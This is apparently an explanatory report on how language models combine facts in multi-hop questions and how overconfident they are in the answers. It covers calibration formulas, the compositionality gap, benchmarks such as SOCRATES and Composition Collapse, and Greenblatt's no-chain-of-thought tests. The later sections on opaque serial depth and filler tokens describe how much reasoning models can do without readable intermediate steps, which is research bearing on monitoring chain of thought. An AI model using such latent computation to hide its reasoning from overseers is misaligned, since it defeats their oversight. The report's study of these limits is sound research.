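# Overconfidence on compositional questions built from individually familiar entities

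## Composed questions and how much confidence they deserve

A composed question, also called a multi-hop question, is one whose answer requires combining two or more facts, each used to find the next. Large language models learn many single facts in training. Combining those facts is a separate skill, and models are often worse at it, especially when they answer without writing out intermediate steps. A model may give the right birth year for an actress and the right host for every Olympic Games, yet name the wrong country when asked who hosted the Games in the year she was born. It may also report near-certainty in that answer. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right.

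*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) uses an example of this kind. The prompt begins "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born" and breaks off after "the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of". It is an unfinished sentence so that a model with no training in following instructions can still complete it. Johansson was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Summer Games, so the answer is the United States.

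Answering "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" takes two hops, where a hop is one step of recall from an entity to a fact about it. The first goes from Johansson to 1984, and the second from 1984 to the United States. Each hop relies on a component fact, either Johansson's birth year or the host country of the 1984 Summer Games, that a researcher can ask about separately. Johansson is the head entity, the United States is the answer entity, and 1984, which the question never mentions, is the bridge entity.

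In symbols, let r₁ map a person to their birth year, and let r₂ map a year to the country that hosted that year's Summer Games. Then r₁(Johansson) = 1984, r₂(1984) = United States, and the composed question asks for r₂(r₁(Johansson)). Because r₂ takes the year from r₁ as its input, a wrong year can lead to a wrong country. Yang and colleagues misprint the birth year as 1948 in places, and anyone who used that year in the second step would get the London Games and answer "United Kingdom".

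When a model answers with the country immediately, any combining of facts has to happen inside the network, which is called latent composition. The model may instead use a chain of thought, first writing out that Johansson was born in 1984 and that Los Angeles hosted the Games that year.

### Four things that can lie behind an answer

How much to trust a model's answer to a composed question depends on which of four situations the model was in.

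A model may lack a component fact. In this literature, "knowing" a fact means only that the model answers the corresponding single question correctly. A variant of the earlier question asks who led the country that hosted the G7 summit in the year Johansson was born. The head entity and first hop are the same, but the second fact (London hosted, so Margaret Thatcher) is more obscure than the host of an Olympics. A model that lacks this fact cannot compose the answer, even if it has learned the actress's biography well.

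A model can also know every component fact and fail to combine them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) isolates this failure with questions such as the birthday of X's friend, where the model has to retrieve the right friend (the bridge entity) from a population of 100,000 individuals. For a held-out group of individuals, the success rate on these combined questions was very low in most of the settings tested, even counting only cases where the model could correctly name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

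A model can also answer correctly by guessing or by taking a shortcut that skips composition. The Johansson question allows both. She was born in the United States, so her name and the answer appear together in a great deal of text, and a model that could not produce her birth year might still complete the sentence correctly. The phrase "the country of" may be enough by itself, because "the United States" so often follows it. To catch guesses, Yang and colleagues remove information from the question and ask again. One version replaces the actress with "the person", and another removes the birth altogether and leaves only "in the year". If the model answers both the full question and a stripped version correctly, they discard the question. They also leave out anyone whose country of birth or citizenship hosted the event, which excludes their own opening example.

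Models also take shortcuts when the facts are in documents they can read. *NeoQA* (2025), a test built on invented news events, included a condition that removed the bridge entity from the evidence, so the right response was to decline. Models did worse in this condition than when they had no relevant evidence at all. Depending on the model, between 69.7% and 90.7% of the errors were answers given as if nothing were missing.

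Finally, the question may have no answer. If Johansson is replaced with someone born in 1985, the first hop still gives a birth year, but the second fails because no Summer Olympics took place between Los Angeles in 1984 and Seoul in 1988. The model should point this out, since any country it names would be wrong.

*MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) contains 700 multi-hop questions, each with a false premise. One asks which Iranian wrestler won the men's freestyle 125 kg event at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried Iran's flag. Those were the 2016 Rio Games, where no Iranian won that event, though Hassan Yazdani won at 74 kg and his name is among the options. Each question has three plausible wrong answers and "I do not know", which is the only valid choice. In February 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose it 46% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Pro 29%, GPT-4o 23%, and three small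 open models between 5% and 19%. Picking at random would have scored 25%, so four of the six models did worse than chance. That is what one would expect if familiar names among the options made the models more likely to choose a wrong answer.

Newer models do better on false premises in general. In *Quantum-Audit* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 handled 65.7% of 350 false-premise questions about quantum computing correctly, and GPT-5.2 Pro 64.9%. But those questions state the false assumption directly, so a model doesn't have to follow a chain of steps to reach it. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that can search, is closer to the 1985 case. Its questions start with valid hops and put the false assumption at a chosen later hop, in wording meant to sound like an ordinary user's.

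### Reading a model's confidence

A model's confidence is its estimate, made before or after answering, of how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers can't read this estimate directly from the network, so they measure it in one of three ways.

The simplest way to measure confidence is to ask for a rating. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) prompts for a whole number from 0 to 100 along with the answer, and the prompt defines 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among four options.

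Another is a yes/no self-judgment, which a researcher can take before the model has answered anything. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, put the question to the model with the prompt "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compare the probabilities that it gives to the two possible replies:

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" gets 0.6 and "no" gets 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, then J = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. An illusion here means that the model judges that it can answer a question and then gets it wrong, and an omission means that it judges that it cannot although its answer would have been right. Before any extra training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged that it could answer 68% of the trivia questions it got wrong and that it could not answer 12% of those it got right, so it was much more prone to illusions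 than to omissions. These were ordinary trivia questions, not selected for being composed.

The last way needs no extra prompt. A model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the geometric mean of those probabilities so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

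A model's confidence score depends on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four question sets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only that text. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The score was below actual accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question, and above it in all 20 with the original prompt. The same answers could therefore look underconfident or overconfident depending on the preceding text, so a claim that a model is overconfident means little until one knows how its confidence was measured.

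### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, 70% are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary of how far a model departs from this is expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by how many answers it holds:

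ECE = Σₖ (|Bₖ| / n) · |acc(Bₖ) − conf(Bₖ)|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 60 are right, and 100 answers at 0.5 confidence, of which 50 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.15. This error ignores the direction of each gap, so identifying overconfidence also requires checking whether confidence is above accuracy.

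In *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions from many languages and cultures, most models were right between 20% and 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a frontier model to estimate its chance of solving each of a set of open mathematical problems, then had it try 87 of them. Its average estimate was 0.617 and its success rate was 0.103. The calibration error was 0.513, almost exactly the gap between those two numbers, so the model must have been overconfident at nearly every confidence level. Even so, it tended to give higher chances to the problems it went on to solve.

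Only some models are overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98 but got about 82% of its answers right, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the plain version of the same test. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), where models had to identify the author of a text, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly underconfident, with 14.9% confidence and 16.9% accuracy.

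None of this settles how a model will do on composed questions, because calibration depends on both the model and the mix of questions. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) illustrate this in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* with a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. Such a model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to trust. Suppose a test has 900 single-fact questions and 100 composed ones, and a model states 87% confidence on each. If it gets 860 of the single-fact questions and 10 of the composed ones right, its overall accuracy is 87% and its calibration error is zero, but it is overconfident by 77 points on the composed questions.

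### The confidence a composed answer deserves

The confidence an answer deserves is its chance of being right. For a composed question that has an answer, we can calculate that chance from three quantities. Let p be the chance that the model recalls both component facts, c the chance that it combines them once it has recalled them, and g the chance that it reaches the right answer by a lucky guess or a shortcut when it fails to recall or combine them.

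The model recalls both facts and combines them with probability p × c, and in that event its answer is right. With the remaining probability, 1 − pc, the composition fails somewhere, and the answer is right with probability g. Adding the two routes:

P(correct) = pc + (1 − pc)g

A missing fact lowers p, a failure to join the facts lowers c, and shortcuts raise g.

Matta and colleagues have a simpler rule. They argue that, by the laws of probability, confidence in a two-hop answer should equal confidence in the first hop times confidence in the second hop given the first. This is the formula above with c = 1 and g = 0. They regard the rule as following from what it means to answer a multi-hop question correctly. They are right if "the second hop" means the second hop as the model carries it out while answering the whole question, because that factor then already includes any trouble in joining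 the facts. But they measure the second hop by giving the model the bridge entity in a separate prompt. This tests whether the model can recall who hosted the 1984 Games, but not whether it can get from Johansson to 1984 and then to the host unaided, which c accounts for.

The same reasoning implies a weaker requirement, that a model should never be more confident of the whole than of a part. Matta and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and used the share that agreed as its confidence. On 31.0% of two-hop questions, the model was more confident in its answer to the full question than in its answer to the second hop alone. Some of these cases may be noise, as 16 draws give a coarse estimate. Some may come from shortcuts, since Johansson's name can make "United States" easier to produce than the bare year 1984 does.

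To find p, one needs the chances p₁ and p₂ of recalling each fact. If the two recalls are independent, so that success at one has no bearing on the other, then p = p₁p₂. They often will not be. A model that has seen a great deal about one subject may have both facts, and one that has seen little may have neither. Without independence, p still has to lie between two bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ p ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

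The upper bound holds because recalling both facts cannot be more likely than recalling either one. The lower bound holds because the chance of missing at least one fact is at most (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂), with equality only when the two facts are never missed together.

Suppose a model recalls each fact 95% of the time, independently, and guesses right 5% of the time when composition fails. The probability that it recalls both facts is p = 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Let c be either 0.06 or 0.93. The lower value is roughly what Yang and colleagues measured for leading 2024 models that answered without writing out their steps, on questions where the bridge entity was a year. The higher value is roughly what they measured for GPT-4o when it wrote out its steps on their whole set of questions.

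With c = 0.06, pc is 0.054 and the chance of a right answer is 0.054 + 0.946 × 0.05 ≈ 0.10, so nearly half of the right answers are lucky guesses. With c = 0.93, pc is 0.839 and the chance is 0.839 + 0.161 × 0.05 ≈ 0.85. These results change little without the independence assumption. In that case p can range from 0.90 to 0.95, which leaves the low figure at 0.10 and puts the high one between 0.85 and 0.89. The guessing rate matters more when c is low. On a four-option test with g = 0.25, the two figures become 0.29 and 0.88, so a multiple-choice format can hide much of a failure to compose.

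If the model instead averages its confidence in the parts, 95% for the birth year and 95% for the host, it gets 95% whatever the value of c.

| | c = 0.06 | c = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is right | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Product of confidence in the two parts | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average of confidence in the two parts | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Overconfidence of the average | 0.85 | 0.10 |

With composed questions built from familiar names, the error is to apply the confidence justified for each part to the whole question and ignore c. Multiplying the confidences instead of averaging them barely helps, because 0.90 is still about nine times too high when c = 0.06. A model will make the same error without computing an average if its confidence rises with the familiarity of the names in the question and doesn't depend on whether it can join the facts.

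Averaging also fails when the model joins facts well but lacks one of them. Suppose p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.05, as might happen with the actress and an obscure summit, while c = 0.93 and g = 0.05 as before. The average of the parts is 0.50, but the chance of a right answer is about 0.09.

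## Measuring the compositionality gap

Nobody can read off a model's weights the chance c that it combines two facts once it has recalled them. Researchers can ask for the facts separately, ask for the combination, and count. This gives the compositionality gap, the share of composed questions that a model answers wrongly among those whose component facts it answers correctly:

gap = W / K

The compositionality gap is W/K, where K is the number of composed questions for which the model gives every component fact correctly when asked for it separately, and W is the number of those K questions that it answers incorrectly. If a model gets both component facts right for 600 of 1,000 composed questions and answers 150 of those 600 composed questions incorrectly, the gap is 25%. The calculation excludes the other 400 questions, even if the model answered some of them correctly.

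*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2023, first circulated in 2022) introduced the measure. Press, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on questions about celebrities that joined a fact such as a person's year of birth to a fact about that year. Larger models answered more single and composed questions correctly, but the single-question scores rose faster, so the gap did not shrink.

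*Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) takes this to mean that more powerful models recall more facts but get no better at combining them. However, K grows as models learn more, which makes this conclusion harder to accept than if K stayed the same.

Suppose a small model answers both sub-questions correctly for 300 compositional questions but gets 120 of the full questions wrong, a gap of 40%. A larger model answers both sub-questions correctly for the same 300 and for 300 more. It gets 60 of the original full questions wrong and 180 of the additional ones. Its gap is 240 out of 600, also 40%, even though it makes half as many errors as the small model on the original 300.

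The compositionality gap can be measured for any two functions r₁ and r₂, not only for facts about people. The test is whether a model that can compute z = r₁(x) and y = r₂(z) can also compute y = r₂(r₁(x)) when it is given only x. Examples include going from the song title "Heartbreak Hotel" to 1935, the birth year of its singer, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. On a range of such tasks, the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, both much newer than GPT-3, still show a gap. It narrows as the models get bigger, though each increase in size helps less than the one before. It narrows faster with size when the prompt opens with an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters then comes much closer to closing it. Some of the apparent failure to combine steps may therefore be a failure to work out, from a few examples, which steps the prompt calls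 for.

In small models trained under controlled conditions, the gap can be almost total. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* reports that three sizes of GPT-2, from 124 to 774 million parameters, answered 93% or 94% of single-fact questions correctly after training on them, but only 1% of two-hop questions. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on an invented world of symbols, so that they knew everything it had seen. They taught it each individual fact, but used only some of those facts in the two-hop combinations they showed it. The model solved new combinations when it had already seen the second fact in other combinations. When it had seen the second fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long the training ran.

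Commercial models learn from text that nobody outside the company can search, and there the ratio is harder to interpret. If a model holds both facts firmly, the previous section's formula gives it a chance of c + (1 − c)g of answering the whole question correctly, where g is the chance of a lucky guess or a shortcut. The gap is whatever remains:

gap = (1 − c)(1 − g)

Shortcuts make the gap look smaller than the true rate of failure to combine, 1 − c, and shaky knowledge makes it look larger. If a model got a component fact right by luck when asked for it alone, it may miss that fact inside the longer question, and the miss will count as a failure to combine. Different groups have worked on these two errors, and no published test covered in this section removes both.

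### Shortcuts and the SOCRATES benchmark

As the Johansson question showed, a shortcut can be an association between the head entity and the answer or a guess from the wording of the rest of the question. Only the association depends on the head entity's name, so a guess works just as well when the name is removed.

Press and colleagues had tried to prevent this by combining facts that were unlikely to have appeared together in training, but the names in those facts could still have appeared together often. An article about an actress is unlikely to mention who hosted the Olympics in the year she was born, but it may well mention the host country for another reason, such as that she lives there. Yang and colleagues, whose Johansson question opened this report, found that 85% of the 2022 celebrity questions were open to a shortcut.

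They built their own benchmark, SOCRATES (a loose acronym for "shortcut-free latent reasoning"), in stages. They first chose fact pairs in which the head entity has no evident tie to the answer except through the bridge, a rule that excludes Johansson.

They then search for the remaining pairs of names in 4.8 billion documents of the kind that models train on, and drop any question whose head entity and answer entity occur together in a document. This rule is strict, since a single passing mention is enough to exclude a question, and most such mentions would teach a model nothing.

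Guesses vary between models, so they need a different filter. One model may complete "the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of" with "the United States" and another with "Greece". Yang and colleagues therefore run the stripped versions of each question on each model separately, and two models can end up with different test questions.

Last, they instruct the model to answer immediately so that it doesn't write out intermediate steps. Latent composability is the share of the remaining questions that a model answers correctly, counting only those where it also gets both component facts right. In the terms used above, this is one minus the gap, with g as close to zero as the filters can make it.

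Yang and colleagues tested 41 models on the 7,232 questions in SOCRATES. Among these 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a latent composability of 8.4% and GPT-4o of 7.6% without writing out intermediate steps. GPT-4o reached 92.8% with a chain of thought, so it had the facts but usually couldn't combine them without writing out the steps. Newer models do better without written steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports 60% for Gemini 3 Pro on a different set of two-hop questions.

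Accuracy varied widely with the kind of bridge entity. The best models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when the bridge was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. A model that does this well on country bridges can have an overall score near 8% only if those questions are rare in the test. If they made up a tenth of it, the model would reach 8% even with every other answer wrong. The overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of bridges, and the score for a particular kind of bridge is a better guide to how far to trust an answer of that kind. The Johansson question has a year as its bridge, which puts it among the hardest.

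Yang and colleagues also scored the models without removing shortcuts, which inflated measured latent composability about threefold. When the true rate is this low, a few shortcuts are enough to triple the score. A model that combines the facts on 8% of questions and gets 17% of the rest right by association or guesswork will score 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.17, or about 24%.

The 4.8 billion documents are a stand-in for the private training data of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and a pair of names missing from them may still occur in that data. That would leave some shortcuts in and make latent composability too high. The filter probably also affects the most famous people most, because it discards any pair found together and a world-famous person appears somewhere alongside almost every large country. The remaining questions would then lean towards people a model knows less well, and latent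 composability for household names would rest on fewer cases.

Another way to rule out shortcuts is to invent the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports fine-tuning several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts. No earlier text can have linked the names in these facts, so a correct two-hop answer is proof of latent composition. The models failed to combine two made-up facts, but they could succeed when one was made up and the other was a real fact they already knew. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of c as a fixed skill that a model either has or lacks. Composition seems to depend on how the model learned each fact, as the results from Zhang and colleagues' small transformer also suggest. However, a few rounds of fine-tuning may be a poor imitation of how a model learns a fact that appears in thousands of documents.

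### What counts as knowing a fact

The opposite error comes from how researchers decide that a model knows a component fact. In the usual test, the model answers each component question once. If it gets both right, any mistake on the combined question counts as a failure of composition.

Testing each fact only once can make a model look worse at composition than it is. Suppose a model always recalls half its facts, recalls each of the others half the time, and never fails to combine the facts it recalls, so its true c is 1. Asked once about each fact, it will be right 75% of the time, and a third of those right answers will come from the shaky facts. When it needs a fact it got right again for the composed question, it will recall it with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, so it will recall both facts with probability 25/36. It will miss the other 31% of composed questions whose facts it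 got right separately, and the researcher will record those misses as a compositionality gap.

In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) deal with this by adding a second check to form a "double gate". A fact counts as stable only if the model correctly answers four paraphrases of the question about it. The model must also correctly answer every sub-question on its own, in the form that the composed question requires. A wrong answer to the composed question counts as a failure of composition only if the model has passed both gates. In the example above, the model would have to answer five questions about a shaky fact correctly instead of one, which happens one time in 32, and the false gap falls from 31% to 3%.

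The protocol was applied to 390 questions built from 79 dated historical facts. To answer a question such as "Which came first, the telephone or flight?", the model needs two dates, 1876 and 1903. A question's depth is the number of facts needed to answer it, so this one has depth 2. A depth-4 question may ask the model to put four events in order or to pick the one that happened between two others.

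These are not quite composed questions in the sense of this report, because the model can look up the dates of the telephone and the first flight independently and then compare them. The prompt also invites one to four sentences of reasoning before the answer. Both differences should make the questions easier than those in SOCRATES, so the two sets of failure rates are not comparable.

*Composition Collapse* compares three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had nearly the same knowledge, answering 87.7%, 88.0% and 89.9% of the single questions correctly. But at depth 2, Qwen3-8B failed on 0% of the questions that passed both gates, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12% and DeepHermes-3-8B on 47%. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the last stage of training. Developers had rewarded Qwen3 for correct final answers, tuned Qwen2.5 with human feedback, and trained DeepHermes to imitate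 written reasoning.

The samples are tiny. Of the 30 questions at depth 2, 17 passed the gates for Qwen3, 25 for Qwen2.5 and 19 for DeepHermes, so the three failure rates come from 0, 3 and 9 wrong answers. If Qwen3 and DeepHermes had the same true failure rate, a difference this large would occur about once in a thousand tries, so it is probably real. For Qwen3 and Qwen2.5, the chance is one in five, which is no evidence of a difference.

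Yu and colleagues ran the same models on three more tests, two of which had far more questions. The table shows the share of questions each model missed after passing the gates.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepHermes-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two events came first (depth 2) | 0% of 17 | 12% of 25 | 47% of 19 |
| Short questions on facts that several models know | 0% of 360 | 10.8% of 360 | 16.4% of 360 |
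| Mixed science and history | 21.0% of 100 | 26.5% of 98 | 23.9% of 88 |
| Harder short questions | 3.4% | 50.4% | 40.2% |

Qwen3 does best on every test, though only narrowly on science and history. The 47% figure looks like an outlier. DeepHermes missed 16.4% of 360 questions, and even that may be too high, because the researchers chose facts that Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and a Mistral model knew consistently but did not apply this requirement to DeepHermes. DeepHermes also did better than Qwen2.5 on the last two tests. So models with similar knowledge differ in how well they combine it, but the evidence that imitating written reasoning makes a model especially bad at this is much weaker than the headline figures suggest.

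### How much the stability check changes

The paraphrase check removes between 15% and 44% of the questions that would have passed on sub-questions alone, depending on the model (an appendix gives 14% to 48%). A model that has answered every sub-question correctly once therefore still has a sizeable chance of getting at least one wrong when they are reworded.

The depth-2 results support the same conclusion. Qwen3 answered 87.7% of single questions correctly. If it had reliably known 87.7% of the facts, about 23 of the 30 pairs should have passed, but 17 did. This is consistent with a model that reliably knew about three quarters of the facts and guessed some of the others correctly.

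The stability check has a smaller effect on the gap itself. Without it, failure rates were 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, depending on the model. The model evidently missed most of the removed questions at about the same rate as the rest, because at greater depths it misses most questions whatever it knows. On these tests, treating one correct sub-answer as proof of knowledge therefore greatly overstates what the model knows and slightly overstates its failure to combine facts. The first error matters more for estimating confidence, because it raises the estimate of p, the chance that the model recalls both facts, and so makes a composed answer seem to deserve more confidence.

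Yu and colleagues describe their failure rates as upper bounds, with good reason. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide whether each answer matched the expected one. When one of the researchers marked 225 of the same answers by hand, Gemini had accepted only 57% of those the researcher judged correct, and only 24% of the correct ones from Qwen2.5. The check deliberately included many borderline answers, so the overall error must be smaller, but it still inflates the failure rates.

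Some of the questions are also faulty because they have two right answers but only one accepted answer. One in the science and history set asks what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. Qwen3 answered with Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, which is correct, but was marked wrong because the expected answer was the Cuban Missile Crisis. *Composition Collapse* presents this as an example of a model losing track of an intermediate value. A sample question in the main benchmark asks which of four events fell between the end of the First World War and the moon landing, and two of them did. A model can therefore be marked wrong even when it has combined the facts correctly. The depth-2 questions avoid this problem because "Which came first?" has only one right answer, but they have the smallest samples.

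One further experiment should carry no weight because its reported results contradict each other. To show that the trouble lies in combining facts and not in finding them, the researchers put all the necessary facts, about invented people and places, in the prompt. They report that Qwen2.5 still failed on 88.9% of the questions whose parts it got right. But for one group of 33 spatial questions, they report both an overall accuracy of 97%, which means one wrong answer, and 11 wrong answers among the 12 questions whose parts it got right.

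### Training a model to combine facts

If knowledge and composition are separate, it should be possible to improve one without changing the other. Yu and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct final answers to composed questions, and varied the depths of the training questions. The model's knowledge of single facts hardly changed. The table shows how often, after training, it failed on questions that passed both gates.

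| Depths in training | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 4 | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

The last two rows also involved longer training and more adjustable weights, so the added depth alone does not explain the change from the second row to the third. In every row, failures fall steeply at the depths the model trained on and much less at other depths.

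The training sets contained 120, 210 and 300 questions. These sizes exactly match the benchmark's cumulative totals, since it has 30 questions at depth 2 and 90 each at depths 4, 6 and 8. The model appears to have trained on the same questions that were later used to test it, in which case some of the steep improvement comes from memorized answers. The safest figures are for depths that were absent from training. After training on depths 2 and 4, the model failed on 59.5% of the questions at depth 6, down from 78.9%, and on 74.2% at depth 8, down from 81.1%. Some of what it learned did transfer, but the benefit shrank quickly at greater depth. Even these questions draw on the same 79 facts, so the model had already practised using many of the dates.

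The researchers also trained copies of the model to imitate answers instead of rewarding it for correct ones. At depth 4, the untrained model failed on 69.8% of questions, a copy trained on final answers alone failed on 63.8%, and a copy trained on full written reasoning failed on 76.9%. They conclude that copying written reasoning "can actively damage composition", but the untrained figure comes from only about fifty questions, so the seven-point difference could easily be chance. The advantage of rewarding correct answers, at 24.5%, is far too large to be chance, though the same doubt about repeated questions applies.

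After the same reinforcement learning, Llama 3 8B had a failure rate of 17.9% at depth 4. The paper gives no figure for Llama before training, so we can't tell from this result how much the training helped.

### Wrong answers and declined ones

The compositionality gap counts every question the model fails to answer correctly, whether it gives a wrong answer with complete confidence or says that it doesn't know. The difference between these two failures matters most for overconfidence.

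Yu and colleagues took 122 questions that had passed both gates for Qwen2.5 and asked them in three ways, always allowing the model to reply that it had insufficient evidence. With the standard prompt, which asks for a few sentences of reasoning, the model got 26.2% right and declined 3.3%. When the prompt asked for the answer alone, it got 19.7% right and declined 25.4%. With a plain question and no set format, it got 15.6% right and declined 45.9%.

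By the usual measure, the plain question did worst of the three prompts, with a gap of 84% against 74% for the standard prompt. But the model answered 70% of the questions wrongly with the standard prompt and 39% with the plain one, because it declined to answer many of them when asked plainly. It needed the same facts each time and had shown that it knew them. Since the larger gap went with fewer false answers, the gap cannot be used to measure overconfidence.

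## Answering in one step and answering in writing

The prompt changed how often Qwen2.5 declined to answer. It can affect accuracy even more, depending on whether the model can write before answering, as GPT-4o's scores on SOCRATES showed.

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token it passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers, called a forward pass. If the first token has to be the answer, the model must do both hops in one pass, getting from Johansson to 1984 and from 1984 to the United States before it writes anything. If it first writes "She was born in 1984", the year becomes part of its input. The second hop is then the same lookup as in "Who hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics?", which the model can already answer. Writing adds no new facts, but c, the chance of combining the facts, rises close to 1 because each step is now easy.

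Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a general limit. A computation is serial if each step needs the result of the one before, as the second hop needs the year. A network's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest serial computation it can do without readable intermediate steps, and they calculate upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. Longer serial computations need written intermediate steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) similarly concludes that a model needs more than a few tokens of reasoning for a serial task, however its developers train it. A model that has learned to skip the writing has the same limit as one that never wrote, because it still answers in one pass.

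These limits explain why models need to write out long chains of reasoning, but not why GPT-4o failed on most two-hop questions. Two hops are well within what a large network can do in one pass, as newer models have shown.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found that their models could combine two of the made-up facts from the previous section when they reasoned in writing. Without writing, the models could do so only if the two facts had appeared together during training or in the prompt.

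### Greenblatt's test

In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested how well newer models combine facts without writing out the steps. One of his examples is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

He began with questions whose answers are whole numbers, such as someone's age at death, an element's atomic number or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. He then used that number in a second question, which asked for the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in the year 1900 plus that number. A third hop might go from the state to its motto or from the winner to their birthday, and some chains had four hops.

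To limit guessing, he chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. He applied the same rule to the intermediate values. He also left out phrases that work almost as names. "The 17th US president" appears so often beside "Andrew Johnson" that a question about that president's birthday is effectively a one-hop question.

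Yang and colleagues searched training text for names that occur together. Greenblatt instead relied on the facts being unrelated, which is reasonable when the bridge between Tesla and radon is a number. Nearly all his questions therefore have a number as the bridge, like the year questions that were among the hardest in SOCRATES.

The models had to give only the answer. The table shows two of them with the plain prompt and with 300 filler numbers after the question. The next part of this section explains the filler.

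| Model | Two hops, plain | Two hops, filler | Three hops, plain | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions right, so on three hops it did no better than chance. Opus 4 was barely above chance on three-hop questions, and every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

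These accuracy figures don't include the check on component facts used in SOCRATES. Some of a weak model's failures are probably due to missing facts, but almost none of a strong model's are. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly but still did worse than Opus 4 on the two-hop questions.

If each join between facts succeeded independently 60% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro would get 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of three-hop questions right, close to the 34% it scored. It would get about 22% of four-hop questions right, but it scored near chance. Four-hop questions may be harder in other ways too, but one would expect a sudden drop if a single pass can perform only a limited number of steps. The drop also means that a model's accuracy on longer chains can't be predicted by multiplying its success rates on two and three hops.

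Greenblatt also tried a narrower set of two-hop questions built from facts he expected to be better known. Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. He tentatively attributes Gemini's drop to its unusually good recall of award winners, which the narrower set left out. Some models seem to combine facts better when the facts are better known, though answering in writing helps much more.

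Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt started its reply for it and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores. He had limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little room to reason, and raising the limit hardly changed the results. The near-chance score on four-hop questions also suggests that Gemini was not using hidden reasoning. The unusual setup may instead have lowered its scores.

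### Filler and repeated questions

Filler tokens are text placed between the question and the answer that contains no information about the question. Greenblatt's prompts used the word "Filler:" followed by numbers counting up from 1. The network processes each number and can use that processing to work on the answer. Repeating the question several times has a similar effect.

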